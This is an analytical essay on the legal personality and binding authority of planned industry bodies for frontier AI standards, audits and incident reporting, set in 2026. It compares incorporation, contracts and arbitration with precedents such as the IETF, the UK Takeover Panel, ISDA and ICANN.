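# Legal personality and binding authority of joint industry bodies for AI audits, incidents and standards

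## What the planned AI bodies would decide and what makes a decision binding

A joint body, such as a sports league, is an organisation that several companies form to make decisions for all of them. In artificial intelligence, the companies are mostly frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They want joint bodies to set safety standards, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and write the rules for reporting incidents.

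A decision of such a body is binding if the party it addresses has a legal duty to follow it and a court, an arbitrator or a public authority can enforce that duty. The duty must come from a contract that party signed, a statute, a treaty, or a law that adopts the body's standards, because founding a body does not create it. The main plans and promises of 2026 either lack such a source or leave it for later.

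### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The name, the timetable and most other details come from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but this was still unconfirmed in early December.

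*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) recounts The Information's report in Chinese and lists SAFA's intended functions. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release. It would write the rules under which developers report safety and security incidents, and work out what the companies' earlier voluntary safety promises require in practice. It would also run a scheme for qualifying auditors, usually called accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognizes that an auditor or certifier is competent.

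The working group is still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that it has enough resources. The group also has not decided who could join SAFA. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under SAFA's standards once their models crossed the threshold.

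It is hard to see how that last step would work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026), and three companies cannot impose a legal duty on a fourth by agreeing among themselves. Meta would have to join or sign another contract that incorporated the standards, or a legislature would have to act. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

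The companies had first wanted something stronger. On 25 June Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposed an independent, industry-backed organisation under federal oversight to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. By mid-July the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials also drafted an executive order, but according to Stan it stalled for lack of support within the administration. According to 李, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

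Losing the federal layer may change little in SAFA's daily work. Its staff could write the same test protocols and incident forms without a supervising agency (a public authority that approves a private body's rules and reviews its decisions), but the loss changes who has to follow them. Even the executive order would probably not have given SAFA full binding authority, since Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that making membership compulsory and the rules binding requires legislation.

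Some people in the industry distrust the plan for other reasons. They fear that SAFA would shut out competitors, especially open-source developers, which is a competition law concern. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that already has all three companies as members, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about risk by founding a new organisation.

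### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious design on 14 July 2026. (He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Other models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would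 be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The body would have no power to delay a release, and a developer that shared its model, failed the tests and released it on schedule would have broken no law or promise. Later, once the tests had been shown to work, all frontier models, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the US market, regardless of their country of origin. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed to warrant one.

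Hassabis calls the move from voluntary review to compulsory testing "formalisation", and this step raises nearly all the legal difficulty. He does not say who would impose the requirement. No agreement would bind a foreign developer that never joined the body, so the requirement would need public power behind it, which in Thomas's view means a statute. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. A voluntary review could perhaps start that quickly, but legislation seldom does.

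The other proposals for a FINRA-style regulator have the same gap. Thomas, who favours such a regulator, found that they roughly agree that it should set standards for models to meet before deployment, but that none describes who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that contested or ignored a finding.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The text is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an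 independent external auditor or evaluator would assess this too. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

The signatories also promised to meet and establish standards and best practices. This overlaps with what SAFA would do, but the Accord doesn't set up an organisation to do this work. Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, pointed out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

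Trump described the Accord as "almost a constitution", according to the Los Angeles Times, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces much of the text, in which the signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This wording suggests that the steps are not already law. The signatories also say they are committed to the controls "Regardless of whether this is required of companies".

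Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a Semafor report of the same meeting, in which the Accord is still "nonbinding".

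The dates make the promises easier to check. A company without an external auditor on 1 January 2027 has plainly missed a deadline, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether its controls are "robust". But setting a deadline doesn't make a promise legally binding. The sources also differ on who made the promises, with the White House statement naming SpaceX where the September reports name xAI. This hardly matters in a press release, but it would in a contract, because a court would need to know which legal person owed the duty.

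David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the arrangement was "no substitute for hard law". The same is largely true of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III launched on 4 December with executives from several of the same companies present. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

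### Four questions about any decision

To ask whether SAFA, or any body like it, would have authority is to run together four questions that can have different answers.

1. Does the body exist in law? If it does, it has legal personality: it can hold rights and duties in its own name, make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.
2. Has the addressee agreed to follow decisions of this kind?
3. Has a public authority given the body power over the addressee? Lawyers call this delegated authority. It comes from a statute or a treaty.
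4. What happens if the addressee refuses?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. If the three companies registered SAFA as a non-profit corporation, it could rent an office, hire engineers and sue a supplier, but registration alone would not let it delay anybody's model. Companies can also bind one another by contract to accept the rulings of a committee that is not a legal person.

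A company can join a body, pay its fees and sit on its working groups without agreeing to obey it. Six companies agreed to the Accord in the ordinary sense, but its published wording gives no one a right to enforce it. Delegated authority, by contrast, can bind a company that objected from the start, which is why a legislature might want to confer it and why constitutions restrict who may hold it.

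Put to the arrangements of 2026, the questions get these answers.

| Arrangement | Does the body exist in law? | Has the addressee agreed? | Is there delegated authority? | What happens on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as reported | Launch unconfirmed | Three companies are planning it; membership terms undecided | No | Nobody has said |
| Hassabis's voluntary review | Not yet; a proposal | Only to the extent that a developer chooses to share a model | Federal oversight proposed, but no power to block a release | No legal consequence |
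| Hassabis's compulsory test | Not yet; a proposal | Agreement would not be needed | Essential; source unnamed | No lawful US deployment; enforcer unnamed |
| White House Accord | No body | Six companies made public promises | No | No stated legal penalty |

### Legal duty and practical pressure

Pressure can have nearly the same effect as law, because a company that may lawfully refuse can still suffer serious harm for refusing. Two events in the summer of 2026 show this. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable them. According to Axios, it then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly after further negotiation and testing with the department.

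Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because the government wanted them to, but only Anthropic was under an order and would have broken the law by carrying on. If Axios's account is right, OpenAI could have refused without breaking the law, though refusing might well have led to an order. A company can also dispute an order's text and stated legal basis, but it has much less to dispute if it gives way to a hint from the White House.

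A joint body could put pressure on developers in several ways. It could publish its findings and let customers and investors react. If the label "Frontier Lab" carried prestige, as Hassabis expects, losing it would hurt a developer. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from developers that comply with standards CAISI has approved. No developer has a duty to sell to the government, so this condition only puts pressure on a company deciding whether to bid. Once the company signs a contract that includes the condition, it has a legal duty to the government, as its customer, to comply.

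Because there are so few frontier developers, all of them under public scrutiny, pressure may be enough to make them meet easy obligations, such as forming an internal team. But pressure has to outweigh what a company gains by refusing, and that gain is largest in the cases that matter most, when a developer has a valuable model ready and a rival close behind. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", so a company could lose its lead by waiting a month. A company may still break the law if it decides that a small fine is worth paying, but a legal duty at least gives a court or an agency grounds to act against a company that is willing to accept the criticism.

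### Three test decisions

Three invented decisions make these distinctions concrete. Each falls within the kind of work that SAFA's planners or Hassabis have in mind.

**Decision A.** A member of a joint body submits a new model for a cyber evaluation, which tests how much the model can help someone break into computer systems. The model fails, and the body tells the member to delay the release by 30 days, but the member refuses.

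**Decision B** concerns a developer that has promised to run a safeguard on its model, say a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. An auditor recognised by the body examines the system and reports that the filter is missing.

**Decision C.** The body adopts a rule that developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A developer has such an incident and does not report it.

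In Decision A, the body orders one company to delay a release by 30 days after a failed test. This is more than Hassabis's 30-day review would allow at the voluntary stage. The company is a member of the body, but whether it agreed to accept such a delay depends on what it signed. A remedy that arrives in six months is of limited use, because the model will have been on the market for five months by then. To be binding, the decision needs a source of authority that works before the release date.

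The auditor in decision B reports that a filter is missing but orders nothing. The report is a statement of fact, and it has consequences only if a contract or law provides for them, for example by letting a customer terminate its contract or an agency investigate. The developer's promise about the filter also matters, especially its wording and to whom the developer made it. Under the Accord, the report would go to a committee of the developer's own board, which would be responsible for getting the fault fixed. The Accord names no outsider with a right to step in if the committee does nothing.

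Decision C starts from a general rule, which the body writes before anyone knows which company will have the next incident. A contract might be enough to bind members, but it cannot bind a developer that stayed out of the body, and the rule is much less useful if that developer may keep its incidents to itself. Breaches are also harder to detect than a refusal to delay a release, because a company that defies such an order releases its model in public, while the body may never learn of an unreported incident. Somebody therefore needs the power to inspect records or question staff, and a developer that has agreed to send in reports has not necessarily agreed to that.

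## What legal personality adds

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run SAFA as an unregistered committee, and it wants to test an unreleased Anthropic model. The committee needs a laboratory, engineers and a confidentiality agreement, but under the traditional rules of English and American law it cannot sign contracts because it is not a legal person. One of the companies has to sign instead, or the committee's members have to sign in their own names. Anthropic may then be handing its most valuable secret to a competitor's employee, and if the model leaks, Anthropic must first work out whom to sue.

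Registering the committee as a company or other legal person gives Anthropic a single party to deal with, which can sign the lease and the confidentiality agreement. It can employ the testers itself, so that they don't work for a rival of the company whose model they are examining, and it can hold access to the model under a duty that continues when an engineer leaves. It can also own the equipment and the copyright in its standards, and take out insurance. If a member stops paying its fees, the body can sue in its own name, whereas a loose group might have to sue through its members, including the one that owes the fees.

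A legal person also shields its members from its debts. If an incorporated SAFA fails to pay its rent, the landlord can claim against SAFA's assets but not, as a rule, against Google's. Google is still liable for debts it has guaranteed and harm it causes itself, and a tester who steals a model is liable whoever employs her. The shield can also hurt people who deal with the body. The Frontier Model Forum had net assets of $974,676 in June 2024, according to its tax return as reproduced by the non-profit filings website Siviq. A developer whose model leaked from a body with similar assets could win in court and recover very little of its loss, unless insurance covered it.

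None of these capacities gives the body power over anyone else. It can sue, but its claim fails unless the defendant owed it a duty. Incorporation creates some duties inside the organisation, since directors must act in its interests and members must follow its bylaws on matters such as votes and fees. Whether members must also obey its safety rulings depends on what they have agreed to by contract.

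### The available forms

The founders of a joint body can choose among several legal forms, or do without one. The forms differ in who controls the body, who pays its debts if it cannot, and how a member leaves.

| Form | Who controls it | Who is liable for its debts | How members leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated association | The members, or a committee under their rules | Traditionally, whoever made or authorised the contract; in some US states, the association | By resigning under the rules |
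| US nonprofit corporation | A board, which voting members usually elect or appoint | The corporation | By resigning under the bylaws; fees already due remain payable |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Its members, who are its owners, or managers they choose | The company | As the LLC agreement provides; in Delaware, a member otherwise has to stay until the company winds up |
| Foundation, in the European sense | A board bound by the founder's charter, often under public supervision | The foundation | It has no members; funders can stop paying |
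| Swiss association | The general meeting of members | The association, unless its articles provide otherwise | By statutory right, on six months' notice to the end of the year |
| Project hosted by an existing legal person | The host in law, often a steering committee in practice | The host | By stopping work; moving the whole project normally takes the host's consent |

Some US states have narrowed the gap between an unincorporated association and a corporation. Several, including Delaware and Texas, enacted the Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, a 1996 model law that lets a nonprofit association own property and go to court in its own name. Members are not liable for the association's debts merely because they are members. Under a revised 2008 version, the association is a legal entity separate from its members. Even an association that has no capacity under state law can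 sue or be sued in its common name in federal court when a federal right is at stake. A SAFA that had never filed any papers might therefore have most of a corporation's capacities in Delaware and hardly any in England, which is awkward for a body that expects to handle models from several countries.

A nonprofit corporation is the usual choice for an American industry body (the nearest British equivalent is a company limited by guarantee). Choosing this form settles little about who controls the body. At Mplify, a Californian body for network and communications companies, each principal member has one vote and can nominate a candidate for the board. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects under Oregon's nonprofit corporation law, has platinum, gold and silver members, who can vote only on specified matters. SAFA's founders could write either arrangement into their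 bylaws, and they could keep control among themselves or give independent experts most of the board seats.

A Swiss association is easy to set up. It becomes a legal person once its written articles show that its founders intend this, and many associations never have to register. The International Organization for Standardization is a Swiss association. If a resolution breaks the law or the association's articles, Swiss law also lets any member who did not consent to it challenge it in court within a month of learning of it.

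The exit rules in the last column of the table matter more for a safety body than for most trade associations, because the member with the strongest reason to leave is the one that has just failed a test. If a developer can resign on the day of an unwelcome ruling, rules that apply only to members will not bind it for long. A Delaware LLC could bar resignation almost completely. The founders of a Swiss association cannot remove the statutory right to leave, though the six-month notice period is a long time in frontier AI.

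A body's name does not reliably indicate its legal form. In Switzerland and the Netherlands, a foundation is a fund of assets tied to a purpose, without members. In the United States, any corporation may call itself a foundation. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, calls itself "the Foundation" in its bylaws, but under those bylaws it is a non-stock membership corporation governed by Delaware law.

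Tax labels cause more confusion. American organisations often describe themselves by the part of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts them from federal income tax: section 501(c)(3) for charities, whose donors can usually deduct their gifts, or section 501(c)(6) for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These labels describe tax status, not legal form. Both corporations and unincorporated associations can qualify under 501(c)(6), and a corporation that lost its exemption would still exist but would owe tax. A body's 501(c)(6) status also doesn't determine whether a developer would have to obey its rulings.

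### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the existing body most similar to SAFA. Its *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, which is a tax category, established in 2023. Its tax return gives its legal form as a corporation, Frontier Model Forum Inc., with its legal domicile in Delaware. It has one class of voting members, each of which appoints one director, and only the voting members can admit new ones. In its first year, which ended in June 2024, it received $2 million in membership dues and spent about $1 million, roughly a fifth of it on lawyers, while it wrote its governing documents.

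The Forum is a legal person controlled by its members. Its three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Under these mandates it has published issue briefs and run working groups, but its mission page lists no power to fine members, inspect their systems or stop a release.

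The conditions for joining are stricter than the mandates might suggest. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a company to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of frontier models, show that it supported outside evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. It also required internal safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". That last condition comes close to decision A, but although the Forum can ask an applicant for evidence that it has a process for stopping a release, the applicant still decides whether to stop one.

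Siviq's copy of the return and the Forum's own pages describe a body with every capacity it needs to do research and hold meetings. If its members wanted it to give orders, they would have to sign a new agreement, like the separate one they made to share information, but they would not have to change its legal form.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

An organisation can also have great influence without being a legal person. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards on which the internet runs, including HTTP, which carries web pages, and TLS, which encrypts them. *Defining the IETF* (Hoffman and Bradner, 2002) states that the IETF "is not a corporation: it is an unincorporated, freestanding organization". Engineers and companies adopted its standards regardless of its legal status, because a product that ignored them would have trouble exchanging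 data with other products.

Legal personality mattered to the people who organised the IETF's meetings, because someone had to sign the hotel contracts and employ staff. For years the IETF relied on the Internet Society, a non-profit incorporated in the United States, which also provided its insurance. The arrangement became muddled as the work grew. In *IASA 2.0 Design Team Update*, Haberman, Arkko and colleagues told an IETF meeting that it was unclear how responsibilities were divided between the two organisations and who spoke for the IETF. Hall lists three new structures that were considered: an independent charity, a supporting organisation of the Internet Society, and an LLC within the Society.

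The IETF and the Society chose the LLC and signed its founding agreement in August 2018. *Structure of the IETF Administrative Support Activity, Version 2.0* (Haberman, Hall and Livingood, 2020; RFC 8711) describes its powers. The LLC raises money, hires staff, buys insurance and keeps its own bank account, and it can sign contracts without asking the Society to review them. It is a separate legal person, although US tax law treats it as part of the Society.

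The LLC "has no authority over the standards development activities of the IETF". Engineers still write standards through the same process, with the same appeals. The founders also separated ownership from management. The Society is the company's only member, as BTW Media's *The IETF LLC and the professionalisation of a volunteer institution* explains, but it appoints just one of the five to seven directors. The IETF's nominating committee picks three, and the IETF's chair or a delegate takes another seat. Sponsors may not receive special influence over the technical work in return for their money.

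SAFA could copy this by having one legal person hold the money, the insurance and the confidential access to models, while a separate, unincorporated technical group writes the standards and reads the test results. This would make it harder for a large funder to pressure the testers, but it would not make developers follow the standards. The IETF had an advantage that a safety body will often lack, because companies gain customers by adopting an internet standard but may lose them by holding back a finished model for a month.

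### The Takeover Panel

The IETF's influence rested on compatibility. The UK Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, which for nearly forty years was also an unincorporated body with no statutory basis, relied instead on other institutions to act on its findings. Financial institutions in the City of London set it up in 1968 to write and apply the City Code, a code of conduct for company takeovers. Companies competing for a target had no contract with the Panel, but they obeyed it because the Stock Exchange, for example, could take away a company's listing. A financial adviser that defied the Panel risked its standing and its licence.

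The courts considered the Panel's legal status in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987). Datafin and a rival, Norton Opax, were bidding for McCorquodale, a printing company. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had broken the Code by acting in concert with others. The Panel dismissed the complaint, and Datafin asked for judicial review, the procedure by which English courts check whether a public body has acted lawfully and fairly. The Panel replied that it was not a public body and that judicial review covered only powers that came from statute or the Crown, which it did not have.

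Sir John Donaldson, presiding in the Court of Appeal, agreed that the Panel worked "without visible means of legal support", but the court still held that the Panel was open to review. The judges reasoned that the source of a body's power was often decisive, but that they could also consider the nature of the power, and the Panel was performing a public function. The government had deliberately relied on it to regulate takeovers instead of passing a law, and public bodies were prepared to punish those who broke its code. A company in Datafin's position had not chosen to submit to the Panel and had no contract to sue on, so without review it would have had no legal protection if the Panel had behaved unfairly.

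Datafin still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with how the Panel had handled the complaint. The judges also worried that bidders would use litigation to stall a takeover. They expected courts to let the Panel's decisions stand while a bid was running and to correct any mistake afterwards, usually by stating the law for future cases.

The ruling made the Panel answerable to the courts but did not give anyone a legal duty to obey the Panel. A body whose power comes only from its members' agreement normally falls outside judicial review. The Court of Appeal applied this to the Jockey Club, which then regulated British horse racing, in *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1993). If SAFA worked in Britain purely by contract, a member with a grievance would probably have to rely on that contract. If ministers came to depend on SAFA in place of a regulator,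 and agencies punished developers based on its reports, a developer that had never joined would have a fair argument for judicial review under *Datafin*.

An EU directive of 2004 required each member state to name an authority to supervise takeovers. The UK then gave the Panel the statutory footing it had lacked, first through interim regulations in 2006 and then permanently through Part 28 of the Companies Act 2006. The Panel's rulings are now binding, and it can demand documents and information and ask a court to enforce its rules. It went to court after Dave King, the chairman of the company that owned Rangers football club, failed to comply with its ruling that he must offer to buy other shareholders' shares. In 2017 a Scottish court ordered him to make the offer, and an appeal court upheld the order the next year.

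The Panel has remained unincorporated throughout, but the 2006 Act allows it to bring and defend court proceedings in its own name. Parliament gave it authority over people who had never agreed to be bound by it, along with the only legal capacity it needed to use that authority in court.

### What incorporation changes in decision A

In decision A, the member refuses to delay its model after the failed cyber evaluation. If the body is an unincorporated committee in a place with no helpful statute, it will struggle to bring a case. Its members have to sue on its behalf, and they must first settle which of them held the test agreement and which employed the testers.

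If the body is a corporation, these difficulties go away. It employs the testers, holds the model under its own confidentiality agreement, and can ask a judge the next day to stop the release. But it must identify a duty that the member would breach by releasing the model. If its only grounds are the member's membership and its own view that the model is dangerous, the judge will refuse, and the member can release the model as planned.

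Incorporation also makes the body easier to sue. A member that thinks the evaluation was careless, or that the body has leaked its results, has a clear defendant, and it mostly cannot recover damages from the other members' assets.

The directors who decide whether to sue may also have conflicts of interest. In a body governed like the Forum, the developer that refused the delay appoints one director, and its competitors appoint the others. The developer's director has a reason to vote against suing, while the other directors' companies would gain commercially from delaying a rival's model. Independent directors would make the vote more trustworthy, but they could not supply the missing duty either. If the bylaws allow it, the board can expel the developer, which may then release its model immediately.

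## Binding members by contract

A contract can supply the duty that is missing in decision A. If every developer that joins SAFA promises in writing to keep a model off the market while a delay order is in force, a court or an arbitrator can treat an early release as a breach of contract, much like a broken lease.

### From a rulebook to an enforceable duty

Binding members starts with a membership agreement, which has to name the right companies. In a large corporate group, the company that signs may not be the one that releases the model, so drafters usually require the signatory to promise that its affiliates will also comply.

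Lawyers use incorporation by reference to avoid copying hundreds of pages of test protocols into this agreement. The member promises to follow "the Rulebook, as amended from time to time", which makes that separate document part of the contract. Without the words about amendment, the member might have agreed only to the edition that existed when it signed. Each new cyber test would then need every member's signature, and a member that expected to fail the test could refuse to sign.

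With those words, the members can change one another's duties by vote. A developer that votes against a rule still has to follow it, because it accepted the voting procedure when it joined. Few companies would sign without some limit on this power. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, can impose new policies on its contractors only on topics listed in their contracts, a limit called the "picket fence". SAFA's members could let a two-thirds vote change the test protocols but require unanimity to raise the penalties. Courts also limit such powers. English courts expect a party with contractual discretion to use it rationally and for its proper purpose, and most American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith.

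The body also has to find out who broke the rules, so the agreement must give it access to logs, staff and models, and penalize refusal heavily. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook for drug testing in sport, an athlete who refuses a test normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping. SAFA could similarly treat a developer that withholds its logs as having failed the evaluation.

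A body that can only expel its members will hesitate to punish a minor breach, such as a late form, so it helps to have a range of sanctions. It might start with a private warning, then publish the breach, suspend the member's vote, demand a payment and finally expel the member. ICANN's standard contract with registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, gives a registrar 21 days after formal notice to fix a breach. If the registrar doesn't, ICANN can suspend its right to register new names or terminate the contract. That timetable would be too slow for decision A, because 21 days would use up most of the delay.

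If the member denies the breach, industry bodies often send the dispute to arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private tribunal's ruling. Hearings can be confidential, and under the New York Convention of 1958 courts in more than 170 states must enforce foreign awards unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies. But ordinary arbitration is slow. Even an emergency arbitrator under International Chamber of Commerce rules normally has 15 days to rule after receiving the file. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) sends a special division to the Olympic Games that aims to decide within 24 hours, since an athlete may be due to compete the next day. A safety body could keep arbitrators on call in the same way.

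An arbitrator cannot enforce its own ruling, so if the developer ignores it, the body must go to court. It would ask for an injunction ordering the developer to keep the model off the market. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court. English judges readily enforce an express promise not to do something. American judges usually also want to see that the harm would be irreparable and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The body would have a strong case if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Its case would be weaker if the model ran on the developer's own servers, because the developer could still switch it off.

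### A multilateral contract without a legal person

SAFA could do most of this without legal personality. The developers could sign one agreement with each other, appoint a panel to rule on failed tests and pay a bank to hold their deposits. Each developer would owe its duties to the others, who could sue it for breaching them.

The market for credit default swaps has worked like this since 2009. A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Thousands of contracts may refer to the same borrower, and before 2009 the parties to them could reach different conclusions about whether it had defaulted. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, introduced regional Determinations Committees to decide the question for the whole market. The original design gave each committee fifteen voting members, ten from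 dealers and five from investment firms. A committee normally needs 80% of the votes to decide that a default has occurred, and if it cannot reach that, the question can go to outside reviewers.

The committees are not legal persons. Their rulings bind because the parties to each swap have agreed to follow them. To bring existing swaps under the new system, ISDA published a standard amendment, and more than 2,000 firms signed up to it. By signing one letter, a firm amended all its covered swaps with every other firm that had signed. In March 2012 the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that Greece's debt restructuring counted as a default, and firms that had sold protection on Greek debt had to settle even if they disagreed with the ruling.

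ISDA's committees would be harder to copy for frontier AI than their legal form suggests. A swap ruling decides who owes money to whom, and the creditor has a strong incentive to collect. But an order to delay a release would require a company to give up sales, and most of the people it protects would not be parties to the contract. A panel would also face the same conflicts of interest as a board of competitors. ISDA's committees draw on a large market, but if SAFA had only its three founding companies as members, a panel ruling on one company's model could consist entirely of people from its two rivals.

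### Chains of contracts

A body can also bind people who have never dealt with it, if its members put its rules into their own contracts. ICANN does this through its contracts with registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Each registrar must make its customers accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which ICANN adopted in 1999. Someone who buys a name from a registrar has therefore agreed to the policy without dealing with ICANN.

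Under the policy, a trademark owner can file a complaint with an approved provider, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, which received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024. The owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The provider's panel can only cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder has gone to court. Courts can reach a different result. In *Sallen v. Corinthians Licenciamentos* (2001), a US appeals court held that a man who had lost corinthians.com before a panel could still ask a federal court to declare his use of the name lawful.

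AI developers could pass duties on in a similar way. A developer could require businesses that build on its model to report serious incidents, and a cloud provider could require customers to accept SAFA's delay orders as a condition of renting chips. The cloud provider's condition would reach even developers that had refused to join, but an agreement among competitors to cut a company off could amount to a group boycott under competition law.

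ICANN can insist on its terms because registrars need its accreditation to sell .com names. Anti-doping rules depend on similar control over access. The World Anti-Doping Agency, a Swiss foundation, writes the Code, and around 700 organisations have signed it, including the federations that run international sport. Athletes agree to it through their federation's membership rules or an event's entry form. A swimmer who rejects the Code cannot swim at the Olympics. SAFA, as reported, would have no comparable control, since developers can sell their models without its approval.

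### Arbitration that members cannot refuse

Athletes and clubs usually have to accept the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) as well. CAS is based in Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court reviews its awards only on narrow grounds. For years this made its awards close to final, but a dispute involving a Belgian football club has changed that in the EU.

FIFA, football's world governing body, forbids clubs to sell outside investors a share in players' future transfer fees. When RFC Seraing broke this rule, FIFA banned the club from signing players. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) considered whether the rule was compatible with EU law and partly confirmed the ban (Sportlegis, 2025), and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court left the award in place. Seraing had also sued in Belgium, claiming that FIFA had breached EU competition and free-movement rules. The Belgian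 courts had to decide whether the CAS award had already settled the matter.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that national law could not make an award of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) final in every case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*, a CAS award is not final if the dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU and no member state's court has reviewed whether the award is consistent with EU public policy. The review in Switzerland did not meet this requirement because Switzerland is not a member state.

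The judges were concerned that athletes and clubs do not freely accept arbitration, which federations generally impose on them, as Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* reports. The ruling still allows compulsory arbitration, which White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* notes may be legitimate because it serves aims such as the uniform settlement of disputes. Dupont-Hissel's *Judgment of the CJEU in the case of RFC Seraing v FIFA*, a press release from the club's lawyers, goes further and claims that awards from compulsory arbitration have no final effect in the EU. This leaves out that an award can still be final once it has passed review by a member state's court. The lawyers also stress that national courts must be able to suspend an award immediately, which would matter a great deal for a delay of only 30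 days.

The ruling is about sport and would not directly govern arbitration between AI developers. But if European customers refused to buy from any developer outside SAFA, a developer that joined for that reason could argue, like Seraing, that it had never freely accepted the arbitration clause. When a body makes it harder to stay out, its claim that members chose to be bound is weaker, and courts have more reason to check its decisions.

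### Outsiders and fair procedure

A contract binds only the companies that join it, but it can give rights to outsiders. The members could let a public agency or a charity enforce the delay orders, which would help if members were reluctant to sue one another.

Courts may also set aside a decision if the body reached it unfairly. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), an English trade association fined a fairground operator £100 for "unfair competition" and expelled him when he did not pay. The Court of Appeal held the expulsion void because his conduct could not count as unfair competition under the guild's own rules. American courts traditionally leave private associations more freedom, but some states intervene when membership matters to a person's livelihood. California's Supreme Court held in *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974) that such an association must give an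 applicant a fair chance to respond to the reasons for rejecting him.

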